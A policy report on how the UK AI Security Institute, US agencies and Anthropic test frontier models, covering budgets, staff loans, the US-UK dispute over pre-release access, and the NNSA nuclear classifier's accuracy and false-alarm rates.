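In October, Reuters converted about £600 million to $800 million, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). This implies a rate of about $1.33 to the pound, which makes £66 million about $88 million.

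| Comparison | US budget used | Published ratio | British budget this implies | Ratio using £66 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ABC News | $10 million | About 8 | About $80 million | 8.8 |
| Transformer | About $15 million | Almost 6 | Just under $90 million | 5.9 |

Transformer's figure is fairer for fiscal 2026, because the centre could spend the loan as well as the appropriation. The Associated Press's lower American figure was reasonable when it was published in November, because the period covered by the loan had ended. Both ratios understate the British advantage because they compare only budgets and leave out the institute's priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion.

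The gap may have grown since. EconoTimes lists £120 million for the institute in the AI package that the chancellor announced on 24 October, to pay for testing, research and technical standards, but does not give the period the money covers. The sum would nearly double the present budget if it covers a single year, but the institute would have slightly less per year than it has now if the sum covers two years and replaces the existing funding.

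More money can make the tests more reliable. In July the institute warned that lower-budget tests may understate how dangerous a model is in a cyberattack, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The result depends partly on how much computing the testers let the model use. A model that fails to break into a simulated network in an hour might succeed in a week, and a hostile state could easily pay for a week of computing. A poorly funded tester may therefore report that a model is safe when it has only shown that the model is safe from attackers with little money.

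### What the tests have changed

In the clearest public example of the institute's work, it and the American centre tested Anthropic's safeguards in 2025, which led Anthropic to redesign part of them. The testers had access to unfinished versions. With only the finished product, they could have found some of the same weaknesses but would have struggled to tell which layer of protection had failed.

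In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic credited the institute with finding weaknesses. This is further evidence that its testers find problems the developers miss, but it does not show that the developers fixed them all.

The institute also works with outsiders. Its contest with the security firm Gray Swan brought in far more attackers than it could employ. It also provides Inspect, its software for running tests, for free so that other laboratories can check or reuse its methods.

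None of this testing shows whether a company can protect its models from theft. Irving, who had recently been one of the institute's most senior scientists, told The Guardian in October that the AI companies do not have security that would stop an adversarial country from stealing their models (recounted in Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). The warning fits RAND's view that protection against the most capable states is still years away.

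### What it cannot demand

Companies give the institute access voluntarily, under agreements that DSIT says it has secured with the major frontier developers. The institute cannot compel a company to submit a model, fix flaws or postpone a release.

Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, challenged the voluntary approach in the House of Commons in May 2026, asking whether it was time to review it. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records her point that pre-release testing had not prevented Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. This is a fair criticism of relying on the institute as a general safeguard, but a little unfair to the institute itself, whose main concern is national security and which could not have stopped the launch even if it had predicted the problem.

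The government says companies cooperate because they value the institute's work. A minister told the House of Lords in June that the institute had early access because it was "very well respected by developers", according to Westminster Brief. This is plausible, since developers often credit the institute's findings, but their respect would not secure that access if their own government objected.

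Most of the leading developers are American. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and signed a new research memorandum with the institute, but it belongs to a Californian company. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company might then launch there later, because Britain is only part of its market. The company might also be unable to comply, because the US government can forbid it to send the model abroad.

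When the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, Keir Starmer's government asked for a British exemption. The US response was "zero chance", according to *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026). A British law would not have changed the outcome, except by forcing Anthropic to break either British or US rules.

The government wants resources from the companies as well as access. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in computing, model credits and technical help for a new biosecurity laboratory. Ministers may be slower to threaten a company with regulation while they rely on its support. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. Its position does look awkward, because it needs the goodwill of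 firms that other parts of the government may soon want to regulate.

### The dispute over who tests first

On 24 September 2026, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) adds that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment.

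Anthropic had already held back its Mythos 5.1 model, which it described as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". It said it was working with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners. De Zoete acknowledged that the institute did not have the model. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

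Nobody has reported a legal order behind the September request, but the request was hard to refuse because the same administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models three months earlier.

A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The concern is reasonable, because if a model can find serious flaws in widely used software, each extra organisation with access increases the risk of a leak, and a short head start gives American defenders time to repair their own systems. The official also said this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". That may be true, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2025 tests, in which the two governments worked together on Anthropic's safeguards.

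Testing in sequence also takes more time than developers usually allow. Suppose each government needs three weeks and the company plans to release the model in four. If they test at the same time, both finish with a week left for repairs. If the Americans go first, the British get one week, and the company has no time to fix what the British find. American users would be among those harmed, since they benefit when the institute finds a weakness in an American model. The two centres have a memorandum on sharing research and testing, so the British might still see some American results, but those results could not replace the attacks the institute had no time to try.

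On 11 October, less than three weeks after the restriction became public, The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed it after private lobbying by Narayan. According to Butcher's account of that report, the institute regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The September reports had named only Anthropic and OpenAI. If Butcher's list is right, the US restriction had also affected Google DeepMind, which is based in London.

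There is less evidence for the reversal than for the original request. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters story, also relies on The Telegraph, and Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to Reuters when it was published. The reports mention no written guarantee, so the White House could presumably make the same request before the next important release.

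The day after The Telegraph's report, Narayan was due to say in a London speech that AI companies must improve their security and could not be left to regulate themselves. The Telegraph expected Narayan to announce legal changes that would make operators of critical infrastructure in Britain report AI-related security breaches. Those operators are within reach of British law, but most of the companies that build the models are not.

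## Staff lent through the TRAINS Taskforce and the UK's Industry 100

The American and British testing centres compete for specialists with companies that pay far more, so neither can hire everyone it needs. Some of these specialists already work elsewhere in government, and others might help for a day a week if they could keep their jobs. The TRAINS Taskforce draws on experts from US defence, energy, homeland security, intelligence and health agencies for AI testing at NIST. Industry 100 places company employees part-time in the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

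### The TRAINS Taskforce

TRAINS stands for Testing Risks of AI for National Security. The US centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced the taskforce in November 2024 and chairs it. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members:

- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office
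- the Energy Department, joined by ten national laboratories
- Homeland Security, whose Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps to protect civilian networks
- the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency

By May 2026, participants came from more than ten agencies. They develop tests, assess risks and run red-teaming exercises together in fields including nuclear, chemical and biological security, hacking and conventional military capabilities. A standards agency needs this help because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. Someone who has never worked on nuclear weapons cannot easily tell whether a model's answer would help build one.

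Much less is public about how the lending works. NIST says each member will lend expertise, technical infrastructure and resources, but its announcement doesn't give the number of staff, the length of assignments, who pays, or whether anyone moves to NIST. A national laboratory could run a test in its own building and send back the result, which might suit classified work better. The "more than ten agencies" involved could therefore be contributing dozens of full-time staff or just attending a regular meeting.

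Membership did not guarantee access to the models either. CISA was a founding member, yet IFP reports that it still did not have access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after the model's release. IFP also describes the White House hastily setting up an interagency task force within days of the release, which suggests that officials did not see TRAINS as the body to handle an emergency. CISA was also missing from the White House's AI task force in November 2026. Experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) thought that without CISA, the group could have trouble working with critical infrastructure operators.

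### Why free loans are the exception

An American agency that wants to borrow another agency's official for free has a legal problem, because Congress gives each agency money for particular purposes. If the NSA pays someone to do NIST's work, it may be spending money for a purpose Congress did not fund, and NIST gets more help than Congress paid for.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, set out the modern rule in GAO's *Questions Concerning the Detailing of HHS Employees* (1985). The Department of Health and Human Services had wound down some regional offices and lent out 78 of their employees, 63 within the department and 15 to other agencies. The loans cost $1.776 million, and most of the work had nothing to do with the grants programme that paid the salaries. A union complained. GAO let those loans stand but tightened the rule for future ones.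 An agency now needs a specific statute to lend someone for free, unless the loan fits one of two exceptions:

- The work is related to what the lender ordinarily does and helps it achieve something Congress funded it to do.
- The cost to the lender is negligible.

Before 1985, GAO allowed agencies to lend each other staff for free, on the theory that they all belong to one government. Congressman French had criticized this theory in the early 1930s, arguing that free loans discouraged cooperation because no department could neglect its own work for another's. He sponsored an early version of the Economy Act of 1932, which lets one agency buy work from another at cost. His argument still seems right, especially for AI specialists, whom every agency is short of.

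The related-work exception probably covers much of what TRAINS does. GAO's *B-230960* (1988) allowed the Treasury to lend staff to a committee for free because their work might save the Treasury effort on its own telecommunications project, which GAO considered "more than a mere mutuality of interests". The case for applying the exception would be strong for an NSA analyst who measures how well a model hacks, since the NSA also needs the answer, but weaker for a biologist who spends a year helping NIST write general testing guidance.

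The negligible-cost exception is much narrower. Lawyers at the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, advised that such loans should last no more than a year, with officials approving at most 120 days at a time. Their guidance, *Non-Reimbursable Detail Agreements*, is at least eighteen years old. Arranging a loan can take nearly as long as the 120 days. *External details*, a handbook for a technology team at the General Services Administration, gives an average of two and a half to three months.

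Congress can write an exception into law. GAO's *B-283510* explains that it did so for a commission on the trade deficit, which could borrow any federal employee without paying. Without such a law or one of the two exceptions, the borrowing agency has to reimburse the lending agency, though in practice it may never be billed. GAO's *Reimbursable Interagency Details* (1999) found that several agencies had lent people to the Small Business Administration on reimbursable terms and had not charged for them.

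### What ten specialists would cost

At the rates in IFP's budget estimate, ten more technical staff for the US centre would each cost $195,200 a year in salary, or about $351,000 (1.8 times as much) with overheads. That salary is the top of the ordinary federal scale for Washington in 2025.

Ten salaries come to $1.95 million and overheads add $1.56 million, for a total of about $3.5 million. That is 35% of the $10 million that Congress allowed the centre for fiscal 2026. Who pays depends on the legal route.

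| Arrangement | Cost to the centre | Cost to others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reimbursable detail | About $3.5 million | None |
| Non-reimbursable detail | Up to $1.56 million in overheads | At least $1.95 million in salaries, paid by the lending agencies |
| The centre buys the work from another agency under the Economy Act | About $3.5 million | None |
| Other agencies buy tests from the centre under the Economy Act | None, if the price covers the full cost | About $3.5 million, paid by the buyers |
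| Loan from a university or non-profit, with costs shared equally | About $1.76 million | About $1.76 million, paid by the home employers |

Lending staff for free shifts the cost of their salaries from the borrower to the lender without reducing it. The lender also loses their work, and it can't simply hire permanent replacements, because GAO's *B-224033* treats a lent employee as still holding the original post. NIST, as the borrower, may still have to provide desks, secure computers and support staff for the ten people.

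The ten would be very unlikely to qualify for the negligible-cost exception, which GAO meant for brief loans of very few people when the borrower has no other practical way to get the help. The lenders would have to show that the work served their own missions, or Congress would have to pass a law allowing the loans.

The last Economy Act route in the table is the most attractive for the centre, because the centre could hire and keep its own staff. But it would need steady customers, and an agency that pays for a test may expect a say in what the centre tests. IFP calls all of these arrangements "piecemeal" and thinks they would not be enough even for its smaller, $26 million version of the centre.

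### Borrowing from universities and non-profits

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) lets federal agencies borrow staff from outside the federal government. According to *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, guidance from the federal personnel office (OPM), the lender may be a state, local or tribal government, a university or an FFRDC. Any other organisation must show that it is a non-profit to be eligible. A non-profit that evaluates AI models could therefore lend a researcher to the centre, but OpenAI or a commercial red team could not.

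The person must have held a career post with the home employer for at least 90 days. An assignment can last two years and may be extended by two more. The two organisations negotiate who pays, and OPM advises that the one that benefits more should pay more. GSA's *IPA toolkit* explains that people on these loans stay on their home employer's payroll, so a researcher who earns more than the federal maximum can come without a pay cut if someone covers the difference.

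The IPA also matters for TRAINS because contractors run most of the Department of Energy's national laboratories as FFRDCs. The scientists there are not federal employees, so an ordinary detail does not apply to them. A laboratory could lend them under the IPA or do the testing itself.

Federal conflict-of-interest law applies to staff on loan to the government. Section 209 of the federal criminal code forbids officials to take a salary from an outside source for government work. The IPA lets a home employer keep paying someone it lends, but an AI company cannot simply put an engineer in a full-time government job and continue the salary. Section 208 forbids officials to work on a matter in which they, their family or their employer have a financial interest, so a professor with shares in an AI company would have to stay out of tests of that company's models.

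The Defense Department has had a separate exchange programme with private companies since 2017. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood (2026) want to extend it to AI posts across the government. They work for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. They also propose a part-time reserve of technologists, appointed as "special government employees", who may work for the government up to 130 days a year without leaving their companies. Special government employees are exempt from section 209 but not from section 208, so an Anthropic engineer could join the reserve but could not test a Claude model.

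### Company staff inside the NCSC

The British government has run a similar scheme for years. Philip Hammond, then chancellor, launched Industry 100 in February 2017 and wanted its private-sector secondees to test and challenge the government's thinking on cyber security. The Paypers, a payments industry news site, reported an early plan to place 100 of them in the NCSC by the end of the 2017/18 financial year, at industry's expense. UKAuthority's *National Cyber Security Centre says it still has roles to fill* reported that roles in web security, connected devices and telecoms were still vacant in August 2017.

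By October 2025 Industry 100 had a record 160 participants, 43 of whom had joined that year. Energy had overtaken finance as the critical sector with the most secondees. Each secondee works between one day a month and one day a week, according to the NCSC. At those rates, all 160 together would supply as much labour as about 8 to 32 full-time staff. The scheme is therefore better at bringing in a wide range of knowledge than at filling a shortage of staff.

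Applicants send a CV and talk informally with the team they might join. Everyone accepted needs Security Check clearance, the British level that normally allows regular access to SECRET material and occasional, supervised access to TOP SECRET. Clearance sets an upper limit on access, but a secondee should see only what the job requires. In its public description of the scheme, the NCSC does not explain how it decides what a bank employee, for example, may see when the work involves a rival bank.

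An industry witness told Canada's parliament that the scheme did not separate companies that might be rivals outside it, according to evidence published by openparliament.ca. Their employees "moonlight" together with government staff on neutral ground, and the government does not pay them for it.

The secondee's company keeps paying the salary, which the NCSC says is "to maintain independence". American law assumes nearly the opposite, that an official paid by an outside employer may serve that employer. Both approaches can be reasonable, because the risk of favouring the employer depends on the job. The NCSC mostly gives advice and does not regulate its secondees' employers, so secondees can make few decisions that would benefit those employers financially. The British government does not always get secondees for free, since Civil Service Careers' *DDaT digital secondment programme*, a separate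 scheme for digital specialists, offers to repay employers.

UKRI, a British public body, has stricter rules for secondees who could affect who gets money. Its *Managing conflicts of interest of EPSRC-seconded staff* covers people on loan to EPSRC, a national funder of engineering and physics research. It keeps them out of decisions about funding in their own field, although they may check whether a funding notice is clearly written. A similar rule would suit AI testing. An engineer on loan from one developer could help build a general test but should not see a rival's unreleased model or help interpret that model's results.

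The published results of Industry 100 are encouraging but limited. NCSC hosts rated more than 80% of secondees as valuable, highly valuable or indispensable to their work. The hosts had helped to choose the secondees and received them for free, so "valuable" is not a demanding standard, and nearly a fifth may have fallen short of it. The NCSC's examples are more informative. Secondees researched threats to aviation, including its satellite navigation, and helped to develop Share and Defend, a system for passing on threat data. They also took part in work with more than 15 countries, including Ukraine and South Korea.

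Industry 100 now includes people who work on AI, but copying it for frontier AI testing would be difficult. A bank and an energy company can share what they know about criminals who target them both without revealing their main products. Only a few companies build frontier models, and the unreleased models to be tested are their most valuable secrets.

### Tours of duty

A third way to get scarce experts is to hire them for a year or two and expect them to leave. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argued for this at a House hearing in July 2026. He said that people with the skills to test models could easily earn more in the private sector, and that the centre should be able to recruit talented people "to come for tours of duty". FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* also quotes him as saying that this "does require resources".

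The US Tech Force, which OPM announced in December 2025, applies the idea across the government. OPM recruits cohorts of 1,000 fellows for technical posts lasting one to two years. Most large agencies are due to receive teams of 30 to 40, led by managers from the private sector. Salvador and colleagues count more than 35,000 expressions of interest in the first month. That is a good sign, although registering interest takes little effort and the figure doesn't show how many of those people could test a frontier model.

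OPM handles the recruitment, but the agencies pay the salaries. Salvador and colleagues propose that Congress spend $50 million so that OPM can cover a third of the salaries, which implies an average of about $150,000. At that rate, with IFP's multiplier for overheads, a team of 30 would cost $8.1 million a year. Tech Force can help the centre find people, but one team of the usual size would use up most of the centre's appropriation.

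Pay limits the programme too. An ordinary federal employee can earn at most $250,600 with bonuses, while Salvador and colleagues cite crowdsourced figures in which median pay for software engineers at a leading AI company is above $500,000. A full-time fellow may also have to sell shares in technology companies. Someone early in a career may accept these terms for a year or two in exchange for unusual experience, but a senior researcher whose wealth is mostly in one company's shares would give up much more.

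### What a borrower gains and loses

Borrowing staff works best when the lender has something the centre could not build quickly. An NSA analyst already has a clearance and knows how foreign intelligence services break into networks. A national laboratory has secure buildings and people who understand weapons. Hiring and clearing a newcomer could take many months, and the newcomer still wouldn't have the experience, so a loan is often faster even with three months of paperwork.

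The lender can also recall its staff. Under the IPA, either organisation may end an assignment at any time, and the guidance asks only for 30 days' notice where possible. The risk is greatest in an emergency, when every agency wants its best people back. It has probably grown for TRAINS because the NSA now has a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme and will need many of the same specialists for that work. In August 2026 the agency's deputy director said it wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

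Divided loyalty is a problem even when both employers are public, because a borrowed official will return to the home agency, which will decide on promotions. NSA analysts lent to the centre would still face their agency's conflict between fixing software flaws and exploiting them. The loan agreement should specify who is told about flaws found in testing and who may pass that information on.

Short assignments also make it harder to compare one model with the next. A test's designer learns which results are suspicious and which shortcuts a model tends to take, and much of that is left out of the written instructions. Under the one-year limit for negligible-cost loans, the designer might leave before the second or third major release, so permanent staff have to retain that knowledge. They also have to manage federal employees, because someone on an IPA loan may lead a project but may not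 rate or discipline those employees.

The US centre has little stability of its own and still lacks a full-time director. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. If the plan goes ahead, the centre will lose experienced people while it depends on staff lent by other agencies.

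Tours of duty add the risk that a tester will soon work for a company whose models they tested. A tester who hopes for a job there has a reason to be lenient. A former tester may improve the developer's own security, but also knows which weaknesses the government looks for. Section 208 covers an employer with whom an official is already negotiating, but not one the official only hopes to join. The centre could reduce the risk by having a second person check important results, though this is difficult with a small staff that keeps changing.

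## The nuclear safeguard built by the US nuclear security agency and Anthropic

Months before TRAINS existed, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had begun working directly with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. NNSA is the part of the US Energy Department that looks after the nuclear stockpile. Anthropic can change how Claude responds, but it cannot judge on its own whether an answer would really help someone build a nuclear weapon. For that it needs NNSA staff, who can recognise the questions such a person would ask but cannot publish what they know.

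The two organisations dealt with this by turning secret knowledge into a list that Anthropic's staff could read, and then into a filter for worrying conversations. Few government tests of AI have led so directly to a new safeguard, but public evidence of how well it works is limited.

### Testing Claude in a classified setting

The partnership formally began in February 2024, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a technical document from 2026. Anthropic relies on NNSA to test its models for nuclear risks and does not run such tests itself.

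Red teaming started in April 2024 with Claude 3 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). NNSA experts tested whether people could use the model to help develop weapons. They later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run until February 2025. Anthropic used its partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use, and believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

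The classified setting matters because a weapons expert can reveal a secret by asking the model a question or by noting that its answer was correct. On ordinary servers, company employees without security clearances might have been able to read both the questions and the notes. Because the experts kept working for their own agency, the arrangement also avoided the legal problems of lending staff.

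Neither partner could force the other to take part. Anthropic had joined voluntarily, and the work had been under way for six months when President Biden called on the Energy Department and other agencies in October 2024 to test AI in classified settings.

Anthropic did not disclose the pilot's findings, but it told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. By 2026 its policy was not to publish the results of NNSA's evaluations. NNSA gives Anthropic "only high-level metrics and guidance" from those evaluations.

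This makes problems harder to fix. The US testing centre could show OpenAI how its attack on ChatGPT Agent worked, but an engineer told only that a model scored badly on nuclear questions has much less information to work with. NNSA needed to give Anthropic something more useful than a score and less sensitive than the tests.

### From secrets to a filter

After a year of red teaming, NNSA drew up a list of indicators that a conversation may be about developing a weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic, the agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed the company's staff to use it.

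A list of warning signs can be less sensitive than the knowledge behind it. A customs officer, for example, can stop a suspicious shipment without knowing how to build anything with the contents. But the list still reveals something about what weapons experts consider important, so NNSA had to choose the entries carefully.

Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts content into categories. This one labels conversations as worrying or harmless, much as a spam filter sorts email. It could get in the way of a nuclear engineering student's coursework if it is too strict, or miss someone seeking help with a weapon if it is too lax.

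The Energy Department's national laboratories also helped develop the classifier. In its account, Anthropic doesn't give a budget or explain how the partners divided the cost.

### A test on invented conversations

NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on synthetic prompts. Anthropic started with examples from NNSA and generated several hundred more, some worrying and some harmless. FedScoop reports a total of more than 300.

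Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right. The company then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process. It reported three figures:

- The classifier detected 94.8% of the worrying prompts.
- It raised no false alarms on the harmless ones.
- It labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

The remaining 5.2% of worrying prompts got through as harmless. (It is easy to get this backwards: Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) originally described the 5.2% as false alarms and later corrected the story.)

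Anthropic's account does not include the number of harmless prompts in the test, but it can be estimated from these figures. Since there were no false alarms, every mistake was a missed worrying prompt. Mistakes made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the worrying ones, so about 73% of the prompts were worrying (3.8 ÷ 5.2). In a set of 300, that is about 220 worrying prompts and 80 harmless ones.

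Eighty harmless prompts are too few to establish a very low false-alarm rate. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6% of harmless prompts would have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of the 80. To show with similar confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

A synthetic test can show whether the classifier has learned the distinction NNSA wanted, at least in clear cases, and can expose obvious mistakes before the classifier runs on real conversations. It is much weaker evidence about people who are trying to avoid detection, because they may disguise their purpose in ways the test writers did not imagine. The final score can also be too high if it comes from prompts like those used in repeated rounds of adjustment. Anthropic doesn't explain whether it kept a fresh set of prompts for the final test.

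NNSA's part in the test has a similar limitation, because the agency supplied the indicators and example prompts and then checked the labels. If its list of indicators left out an important warning sign, the test probably didn't cover it either.

### Why a low false-alarm rate can still mean many false alarms

Nearly three-quarters of the prompts in the test were worrying. The proportion among real users' prompts must be tiny, so a flag is more likely to be a false alarm in real use than it was in the test.

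Suppose people have a million conversations with Claude about nuclear topics, and ten of them are worrying. A classifier that detects 94.8% of worrying conversations would flag nine or ten of them. The number of false alarms depends on how often it wrongly flags the other 999,990.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Worrying conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
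| 3.6% | About 36,000 | 9 or 10 | About 1 in 3,800 |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 9 or 10 | About 1 in 100 |
| 0.001% | About 10 | 9 or 10 | About half |

In general, the share of flags that are correct is dr ÷ (dr + f(1 − r)), where d is the detection rate, r is the proportion of conversations that are worrying and f is the false-alarm rate. When r is very small, f must be very small too, or false alarms will far outnumber the real cases. Improving d hardly helps, since even a perfect detection rate would add less than one correct flag in this example.

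This example uses invented figures for the number of conversations and the proportion that are worrying, but the problem is real. With a false-alarm rate of 3.6%, the classifier would have produced only about three wrong flags and more than 200 correct ones in Anthropic's test, so it would have looked excellent.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. If the flag blocks the answer, a thousand students and journalists lose access to legitimate help. If it sends the conversation for review, they lose some privacy, and somebody has to pay for the review.

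### What happened with real users

By August 2025 Anthropic had deployed the classifier on a percentage of Claude traffic, as an experimental part of its system for finding misuse. It soon raised false alarms when events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, flagging some conversations that were only about the news.

Anthropic caught these mistakes with a second check, which it calls hierarchical summarisation and which looks at several flagged conversations together. The extra context showed that people were discussing current events.

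If a second check dismissed 99% of the false alarms in the middle row of the table and kept 90% of the correct flags, about ten false alarms and eight or nine real cases would remain, few enough for human reviewers to handle. However, the whole system would then catch only about 85% of worrying conversations, because the second check would also dismiss some that the first had correctly flagged.

Anthropic reports that the classifier also caught worrying content in real use. In its example, the company's own red team was testing Claude with deliberately harmful prompts. The testers didn't know the classifier was running and hadn't written their prompts for it, so this was a fairer test than the synthetic one. But they were still employees imitating an attacker, and Anthropic gives no example of catching an outsider who was trying to develop a weapon.

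It also does not give the number of conversations flagged or the share that turned out to be worrying. The detection rate among real users would be even harder to measure, because the classifier produces no alert when it misses a conversation. Anthropic would have to review a large sample of unflagged conversations to find even a few misses.

### Sharing the method with competitors

A user whose request Claude refuses can try another company's model, so the safeguard would be more effective if other developers adopted it. Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In its announcement, Anthropic called the partnership a possible "blueprint" for any developer.

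The forum is a plausible channel for this. The large AI laboratories already use it to share a test of virology knowledge, according to the Opus 4.6 system card. A nuclear classifier is harder to share, because it depends on a list of indicators that a government agency released to one company. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. The announcement, however, describes each developer building similar safeguards "in partnership with NNSA", which would take more of the agency's time and might require separate permission to use the indicators. Each developer would also have to measure false alarms among its own users.

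Anthropic's announcements describe what it intended to share, but they are not evidence that any other developer has deployed a version of the classifier.

Wider adoption would still leave gaps because the classifier is separate from the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, or steals the weights of a closed one, could run it without the classifier.

### What outsiders can check

In October 2025, the journalist Gault (2025) asked in *Anthropic Has a Plan* whether the safeguard would work. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, dismissed Anthropic's promise as "security theater". Khlaaf argued that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it has none to reveal and the classifier protects against nothing.

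The argument is strong if secrets are the only danger. But a model might also help a user by gathering scattered public information, explaining it clearly and correcting their mistakes. NNSA's red team was in a position to find out whether Claude does this well enough to matter in nuclear weapons work. Because the results are secret, Anthropic cannot show the public that the threat is real, nor can Khlaaf show that it isn't.

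Anthropic says the secrecy is meant to protect sensitive nuclear information. Publishing the indicators would also help people avoid detection. These are good reasons to withhold the indicators and the test prompts, but much weaker reasons to withhold the number of harmless prompts in the test, the number of real conversations flagged each month, or the share of flags upheld on review. Those figures would let outsiders judge the burden of false alarms without learning what triggers a flag.

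People with security clearances could check the rest. Scientists at a national laboratory who had no part in building the classifier could write their own test conversations, withhold them from Anthropic until the test, and publish only the scores. This would be especially useful because both partners have an interest in the classifier's success. NNSA wants to show that its expertise is useful to industry, and Anthropic was seeking government business during the pilot.

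### The break with the government in 2026

On 27 February 2026, after a dispute over military use of Claude, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. PBS reported that Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The order also applied to civilian agencies. A week later, Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, quoted an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology.

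There is no clear public record of how that review affected the nuclear work or whether NNSA staff still test Claude, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

The Opus 4.6 system card, from earlier that February, had a section on nuclear risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, has none. This may reflect a policy change rather than the dispute. On 24 February, three days before the president's order, Anthropic (2026) published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework it uses to manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI models and automated research, but has no category for nuclear weapons.

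Some joint testing with the government continued. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) describes recent cooperation between Anthropic and US agencies. The report appeared in June, while the company was under the export controls that the Commerce Department agreed to lift by 1 July (Kelley and DiMolfetta, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, 2026). That testing concerned software flaws, so it is only weak evidence that the nuclear partnership survived.

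Anthropic could keep running the classifier without the government's help, since it operates on the company's own traffic. But it would still need NNSA to red-team new models and revise the indicators. Otherwise, the company would be checking conversations with much more capable models against indicators based on tests of Claude from 2024 and early 2025.

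## Classified testing and early access under Executive Order 14409

Anthropic needed government weapons experts because its own staff could not judge whether an answer about nuclear weapons was dangerous. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, applies similar reasoning to hacking. Government specialists measure a new model against a classified standard, and the NSA has the largest role. Unlike the nuclear partnership, the order also gives officials a say in which organisations receive a powerful model first.

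Participation is formally voluntary for developers, but before officials had finished writing the rules, the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to restrict a third.

### What section 3 provides

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives three departments 60 days to set up the scheme: the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA's director) and Homeland Security (through the director of CISA, the civilian cyber agency). They must consult the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's science adviser and the Commerce Secretary (through the director of NIST).

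The departments must first develop a classified way to measure models' hacking ability and choose the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and others in the Defense Department. That phrase could refer to choosing the threshold, to deciding whether a particular model reaches it, or to both. The law firm Cooley, in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), takes it to mean that the director designates models. The order leaves NIST's director off this second list of people to consult, although NIST houses the government's AI testing centre.

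The departments must also design a voluntary framework with the developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

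The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. The order does not limit how long the partners can have the model before its public release. It also does not guarantee that the developer will see the results, because officials share their assessments only "as appropriate".

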